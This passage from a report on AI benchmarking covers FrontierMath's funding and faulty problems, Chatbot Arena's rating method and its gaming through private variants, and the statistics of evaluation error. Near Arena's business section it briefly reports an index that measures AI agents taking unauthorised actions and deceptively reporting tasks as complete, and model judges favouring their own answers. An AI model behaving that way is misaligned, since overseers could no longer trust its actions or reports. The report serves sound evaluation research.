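The judges clearly disagreed, since a difference of 11.6 points is more than four standard errors. But the experiment cannot show which judge was biased. Perhaps the Claude-trained copy was better and GPT-4o failed to give it credit, or perhaps the two copies were equally good and only Claude favoured its own. A neutral third judge would have helped. Bansal and Maini also calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the judges may work differently. But these figures differ only because the formula divides by a different number for each judge. The numerator is 93 votes in both cases, because each judge made 803 choices.

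Human annotators may show more or less of this bias than two language models. The bias matters most for tests of style and helpfulness. On a chemistry test with numerical answers, an annotator's taste has little effect, and shared prompts are a bigger risk.

Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations do the training and the testing. Disclosure is easy and helps readers see which results to treat with caution. Separation is a stronger safeguard but harder to arrange, because few specialists can write hard questions and developers are often the ones willing to pay them.

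### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without naming its funder. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them, and the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role without its permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing a record score with its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

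Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had the FrontierMath problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. In a reply quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI added that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from using the material in training. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, it could have used the scores to choose between versions of a model.

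The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper holdout would consist of problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right that withholding only solutions is weaker, because a company with the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI later withheld 20 problems completely, all from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro on the problems with and without OpenAI access:

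| Part | OpenAI's access | Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what a leak would cause. In Tiers 1–3 the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to 25 points, so the holdout is too small to rule out a large effect. The gap may also exist because the held-out problems are harder. Epoch AI could check this by measuring the same gap for models from Anthropic and Google, which do not have OpenAI's access.

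FrontierMath also shows how long mistakes can go unnoticed in a hidden test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of these had been in use since the launch 19 months earlier. Only 12 problems are now public, so outsiders had little chance to find the errors.

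Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. It now states OpenAI's role on FrontierMath's web pages, though OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's newer *FrontierMath* project uses mathematical problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to leak or for a model to memorise in training. The project's announcement names its funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. A program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch AI sells access to the program on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals. But Epoch AI removes each problem once someone solves it, so the benchmark cannot give comparable scores for different models.

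### Checking a test that outsiders cannot read

An outside auditor could check a hidden test under a confidentiality agreement. Three academics review ARC Prize's scoring, security and publication rules, but not each result. ARC Prize's staff and board members must withdraw from decisions about any laboratory in which they have an interest. To let an auditor see the part of FrontierMath that OpenAI funded and owns, Epoch AI would need OpenAI's written permission.

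Publishing a sample lets many more people look for mistakes. If 42% of a benchmark's problems are faulty and the owner publishes 12 at random, the chance that all 12 are sound is only about 0.1%. At a 5% error rate, the chance is 54%. A small sample can therefore reveal a very bad test but cannot show that a test is good. The owner has to draw the sample at random. ARC-AGI-3's public games, for example, are harder than the semi-private ones, so they are a poor guide to the difficulty of the official test.

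A cryptographic commitment shows that the owner has not changed the test after seeing the results. The owner runs the file of questions and answers through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes the code before any model takes the test. When the owner retires the test and releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, because a changed file would almost certainly give a different one. The owner could also retire a few questions at a time by publishing a separate code for each question, with random text added before hashing so that nobody can guess the contents from the code.

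The method cannot show that the questions are good or that no client received an early copy. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, would also use commitments to stop developers from submitting only their best versions. For this to work, developers would have to register every version before learning its score.

Secure computing addresses the leak through the API. Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside an enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company operating the computer cannot read it. The procedure has four main steps:

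1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no access to the contents.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software running inside. Both parties compare it with the hash of public source code that they have agreed to trust.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Each side may hide parts of its code, but those parts can use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
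4. The model answers the prompts, the enclave releases overall results to the evaluator, and then it shuts down.

The researchers estimated the extra computation at less than 5%. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of data, so their work was a large step towards practical use.

The evaluators still had to trust the chip makers not to help Google, which owned both the model and the cloud in this pilot. The guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. The evaluators also needed to know that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use, which they could check roughly by comparing the two models' answers to public questions. If only overall results leave the enclave, nobody can review individual failures for errors in the answer key or the grading. The enclave also does not prevent overfitting through repeated scores,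 so the benchmark's owner still needs to limit submissions.

### Developers' internal benchmarks

When a developer writes, runs and reports its own hidden test, outsiders can check almost nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) describes one such test, Expert-SWE, as a set of long programming tasks that would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. The announcement reports scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but does not give the number of tasks or results for other companies' models.

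Without the number of tasks, a reader cannot tell whether the 4.6-point gain could be due to chance. If the two scores came from independent sets of tasks, each set would need about 750 tasks for the gain to be significant. Both models presumably attempted the same tasks, so fewer might be enough, but only OpenAI has the results needed to calculate how many. OpenAI may also have used the benchmark to guide GPT-5.5's development, which could make the score too high for the same reason as the best of 20 submissions.

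A company can also choose which benchmarks to emphasise. The table at the top of the announcement includes Expert-SWE but leaves out SWE-Bench Pro, the public test, whose results appear further down. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.9 points on that test and scored 58.6%, behind Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3%. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* relays a similar complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI had a reasonable case for giving SWE-Bench Pro less weight, given its memorised and broken tasks, but readers cannot tell whether Expert-SWE is any better.

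Other companies besides OpenAI do this. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and that Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. Such tests can be very useful inside a company, where engineers can inspect the tasks and compare successive models under the same conditions. Running rivals' models on them would mean sending the tasks to competitors' servers, which is a fair reason to leave those results out. A developer could still publish the number of tasks, the standard error and how many times it ran the test during development without revealing any questions.

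## Ranking models by crowdsourced human votes

A hidden test still needs an answer key, but many everyday requests, such as writing an apology to an unhappy customer, have no single correct answer. Chatbot Arena needs no key because visitors submit their own requests and vote between two anonymous answers. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

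### From a vote to a rating

The site labels the two answers A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers also discard conversations that mention a model or company by name, because the voter might then know which model wrote which answer (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

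A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into ratings. If model A has rating *R*ᴀ and model B has rating *R*ʙ, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so it predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if no votes compare them directly. The fit also needs a rule for ties. For example, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each model and leaves out "both are bad" votes.

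A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. Smaller leads take many votes to establish:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed to distinguish it from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | about 50 |
| 50 | 57% | about 190 |
| 20 | 53% | about 1,200 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 19,000 |

With 1,200 votes, the margin of error is 0.98/√1,200, or 2.8 percentage points. A 20-point rating lead should raise the stronger model's win rate above 50% by about the same amount, so a real lead of that size would miss significance about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,400 votes. Two models need fewer direct comparisons than that because votes against shared opponents also help. Arena now lists a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

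### New questions and changing voters

Unlike fixed tests, crowdsourced voting produces ratings with no ceiling, because a better model can always win more votes than the current leader, and it prevents developers from training a model on the questions in advance, except where visitors repeat earlier ones. Some prompts do recur. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, where many of them worked. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 recurred word for word in January, or 9% including close variants.

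Ratings also depend on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 and about 20 points, though 30 prompts give only rough estimates.

The mix of questions has changed a great deal. Singh and colleagues report that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two models. These chats contain longer and harder requests. Their voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting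 with, so Arena added corrections for both biases. Outsiders can rerun the calculation on the votes that Arena releases, but nobody can collect the votes again from the same visitors asking the same questions.

The voters' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters often saw in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who had arrived in 2023. Chen and colleagues think better models raised everyone's expectations. They adjusted for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts, but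 their data did not include the prompts' text, so more demanding requests could still explain part of the rise.

This drift matters much less for rankings. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model of August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a rating lead of about 220 points. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, so a leaderboard based on how many voters were satisfied would have shown almost none of this progress.

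### How well votes track quality

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but the voter may not have checked whether it was true. Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgments on 160 battles that pitted GPT-4 Turbo against one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students served as the experts, spending three to five minutes on each battle and checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues consider high.

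These figures are less impressive than they look, because everyone mostly preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Two people who voted at random, but each chose it at the observed rates, would also agree often. The last column below estimates how often they would agree, ignoring ties.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
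| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

A single vote is weak evidence of which answer an expert would choose. Random mistakes do less harm to a ranking, because they average out over thousands of votes and mainly shrink the gaps between models. For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B, compared with 87% to 89% of the experts' votes. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer can distort the ranking however many votes are collected.

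Surge AI claims that voters favour answers that look impressive. Its staff disagreed with 52% of 500 votes they reviewed. The company sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the percentage depends on how it chose the votes and treated ties.

Better evidence comes from the platform's own data. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry fit in 2024: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is

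$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The fit jointly estimates the models' ratings and how many rating points *z* is worth. Suppose a *z* of 1 is worth 100 points, and A writes 600 tokens where B writes 200. Then *z* is 0.5, and the extra length gives A 50 points, enough to win 57% of votes against an equally good model. The adjusted ratings leave those points out.

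Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can overcorrect, removing credit a model deserved when its answer is longer because it includes a useful explanation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on another site, Compar:IA, and found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning.

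Tone also affects votes. In 2025 Arena had a Gemini model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. None of these features measures flattery directly, so adjusting for them would not remove any votes a model gained by calmly and briefly agreeing with a visitor's mistaken belief.

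### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. People who tried the public version were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had tuned for conversation. Surge AI describes this version answering a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

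In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to update its rules. The experimental version lost places when LMArena later adjusted for style and tone. The original rating may well have accurately measured what voters thought of the experimental version, but readers mistook it for a rating of the model they could download.

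### Private tests and unequal data

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried on the site. Singh and colleagues combined published votes, leaderboard records and battles they had collected themselves into a dataset of 2 million battles and 243 models. They estimated who had made the anonymous models by asking the models, a method they admit is approximate. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta. Developers saw the results and could release whichever variant they liked, while the other scores stayed private.

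How much this raises a rating is disputed. If all 27 variants were equally good and each had 3,000 votes, chance alone would put the best score about 13 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, reporting about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

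The researchers also ran two small tests on the real site. In the first, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That was correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score still moves ahead of four models because of that noise. In the second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

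Fresh votes after release remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, as LMArena points out, but the part that comes from choosing the variant Arena's voters prefer remains. LMArena regards that choice as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the voters' favourite may not be the most accurate variant, and a developer who tests only one model cannot choose among variants. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address this selective publication.

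Developers also received very different amounts of data. On its busiest day, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Reweighting in the fit is meant to keep this from biasing the ratings, but the developer of a model that is shown more often still collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

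LMArena criticised a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and said the true share was 40.9%. Most of the gap seems to come from different definitions of "open". The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which Singh and colleagues put at 8.9% in their final version. Adding their 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

To test whether the data help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three data mixtures. They then measured how often a GPT-4o judge rated each version's answers above those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site.

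| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. LMArena correctly objects that no person voted in this experiment, so it cannot show a 112% gain on the live site. But the experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve answers to Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, and a large developer would have far more of this data than Cohere used.

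The last complaint is that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort ratings when the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would be rated too low for the newer mix. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar shift with four invented models, and retiring one of them changed the order of all four. They gave the models very different strengths on two kinds of task, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

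### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if LMArena had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. LMArena (2025) nevertheless changed its rules in May. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would stay "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

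The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, go further in one respect. Any model that a developer has tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. On the main recommendations, the record is mixed:

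| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models only to their developers |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Choose the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
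| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has weakened its commitment to sharing data. Under its current rules, it commits to sharing only portions, so outsiders may not be able to recalculate every rating.

### How few votes can change first place

A dishonest voter who can tell which model wrote an answer can vote for a favourite every time. Singh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers cheaply identified anonymous models and showed that targeted votes could raise a model's rank. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found removing a few votes can change which model ranks first.

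The second result is possible because the top models' ratings can be very close. When two models are about equal, one rating point corresponds to 0.14 percentage points of win rate. For a model with 5,000 votes, changing about seven losses to wins therefore raises its rating by roughly one point, which puts it in first place if it trailed the leader by less than that. A rating based on 5,000 votes has a standard error of about 5 points, so a one-point lead is not good evidence that the leader is better. Raising a model's rating by 50 points would take several hundred changed votes.

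LMArena's defences include checks for bots, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a statistical search for unusual voters. Chiang and colleagues tested an early form of this search on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 unusual users, missed the other 12 and wrongly flagged one normal user. The users it missed behaved normally some of the time, as a careful attacker would.

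### Arena as a business

The site has grown from about 240,000 votes in January 2024 to more than 82 million in June 2026, when Arena reported over 10 million monthly users. Visitors use the models for free, and AI developers and other companies pay for evaluations. Developers can also pay to test unreleased models on Arena's users, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

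Arena earns money from companies it ranks, the same conflict of interest that Scale AI faces. Arena's public ranking code helps outsiders check the calculation, but they cannot see the private tests.

Arena also no longer relies only on votes. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking in July that accounts for factual accuracy, and an Alignment Index in October that measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively report a task as complete. Since June, Arena has ranked agents partly by user behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent produces. Such signals need validating too. One of them, "steerability", originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the definition in September.

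### Arena-Hard and model judges

Arena-Hard, the test used in the fine-tuning experiment, was designed to turn Arena's prompts into a repeatable benchmark. It consists of 500 challenging prompts, selected using criteria such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Each tested model answers all of them, and a language model compares every answer with one from a fixed reference model. A developer can run the test without waiting for votes, and another tester can repeat it with the same prompts, reference answers and judge.

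LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings and three times as much separation between models as MT-Bench, an older test. A high correlation is easier to reach when the models differ widely. If their true ratings were spread evenly over 400 points, a test with typical errors of 20 points would still have a correlation of about 98.5%, but it would often put two models only 20 points apart in the wrong order.

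Fixing the prompts also removes the live site's protection against memorisation, and replacing the voters with a model introduces that model's biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. A model whose answers people chose 40% of the time would, as judge, choose them 68% of the time. Using a judge from another company avoids this bias, but changing the judge can change the scores. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o, for example, while LLM Stats lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so their results are not directly comparable.

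Model judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In Chiang and colleagues' 2024 sample, GPT-4 matched the experts' choices 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as crowd voters did. But this agreement does not make a model judge a good measure of correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of model judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

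In July 2026, Arena introduced its own substitute for voters, AutoEval, which rates a new model while human votes accumulate. AutoEval uses reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Because these models learn from past votes, they probably also learn the voters' preference for long or cheerful answers. Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a live test. This saves time, but it also lets a developer select for the voters' tastes among far more variants than the 27 that Meta tested.

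## Getting the same result twice

Suppose one laboratory reports that a model scored 70% on the 400-question chemistry test and another reports 66% for the same model. The model may have answered differently the second time, or the laboratories may have used different instructions, tools or computers. Someone choosing between two models also needs to know whether the better one would stay ahead on 400 new questions of the same kind. It might not, even if it gives identical answers on every run. A lead that holds on new questions could also disappear when another laboratory uses different software.

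### Two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 280 of the chemistry questions correctly and model B answers 268, a gap of 3 points. A reader who knows only these totals would calculate the standard error of the gap from the standard errors of the two scores, which gives √(2.29² + 2.35²) ≈ 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.4 to 9.4 points.

The tester can do better, because both models answered the same questions:

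| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 250 | 30 |
| A wrong | 18 | 102 |

The gap comes entirely from the 48 questions on which only one model was right. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If *b* is the number of questions only A got right and *c* the number only B got right, this gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

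With *b* = 30, *c* = 18 and *n* = 400, the paired error is 1.7 points, about half the unpaired one. The interval now runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so there is still no clear difference. An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the models still disagreed on 12% of questions, a tester would need about 1,040 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap. Without pairing, the tester would need about 3,760.

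Readers often check whether two models' confidence intervals overlap. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, applies this check to scores of 83 and 87 out of 100. The check is too strict when both models took the same test. If A had correctly answered 20 chemistry questions that B missed, and B had correctly answered 8 that A missed, their separate intervals would overlap heavily, but the standard error of the paired difference would be 1.3 points and the 3-point gap would be statistically significant.

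Few developers publish results for each question, so outsiders usually have to approximate the paired error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired error of the gap between two models is close to the standard error of a single score. For the chemistry test that would be 2.3 points. The paired error for A and B is smaller because their results agree unusually often. Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between two models' results, which is 0.72 here, so that readers can calculate the paired error from the two models' separate standard errors.

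### Questions that share a source

These formulas treat the questions as independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or include several versions of one problem. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare the ordinary standard error with a clustered one, which allows for related questions. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages.

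The effect depends on how many questions share a source and how similar the results on them are. If each source supplies *m* questions, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two questions from the same source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates versions of school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 from different numbers of templates:

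| Templates | Problems per template | Typical error of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in every row, so it did not reflect the score's loss of precision. The correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74, which would give a chemistry test with 20 versions of each of 20 templates a standard error of 8.9 points. The earlier figure of 10.2 was only slightly too high, though it was based on the pessimistic assumption that a model solves either every version of a template or none.

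Tasks from the same software project are much less alike, with a correlation of only about 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the typical error from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones.

The usual remedy is to estimate the variation between sources from the test itself, but this fails when there are few sources. When Qiu did this with two projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other systems' published results and widened the intervals to match, which raised the figure to about 95%. Ten earlier submissions were usually enough to plan the test of a typical new system, although the correlation varies between systems.

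### Repeated runs

A model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If each question gets *K* attempts and the tester averages them, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance between attempts}}{K}\right)$$

More attempts at each question reduce only the variance between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between attempts. With 400 such questions, the standard error is 2.5 points for one attempt each, 2.0 for two and 1.8 for four, and no number of attempts can bring it below 1.4. A tester who treated four attempts at each question as 1,600 independent answers would report 1.25 points, which is below that minimum.

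Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 tasks, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if the tester uses neither pairing nor repetition. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

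Scores for agents, which take many steps and use tools, can vary a good deal between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

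Two typical runs differ by less than those ranges suggest, but the difference still matters. If a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, two single runs of the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

Published error bars often leave out some of this variation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2.3 points should then be between 3.8 and 5.8.

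NIST has tested a more flexible method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. In many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods, but this depends on the method's assumptions fitting the data.

### When the test is small

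The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions or the score is near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 19 of 20 questions right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. For one that gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the model could never make a mistake.

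Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

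Here *p̂* is the measured score and *z* is 1.96. The interval contains every true accuracy that would make the measured score reasonably likely. It runs from 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

For a score of 70% on 400 questions, the two methods differ by only about 0.2 points. The choice of method matters more for small tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, or for a single field or skill within a larger test. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors are unreliable on small tests, so Miller's correction for related questions does not solve this problem.

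### Why temperature zero does not fix the answers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token and so should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and all the text generated afterwards depends on that token.

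The order in which a server adds numbers, and therefore the model's answer, can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and their software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Another common explanation is that a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but Horace He shows that this is not the main cause. In his test, a graphics chip repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result each time.

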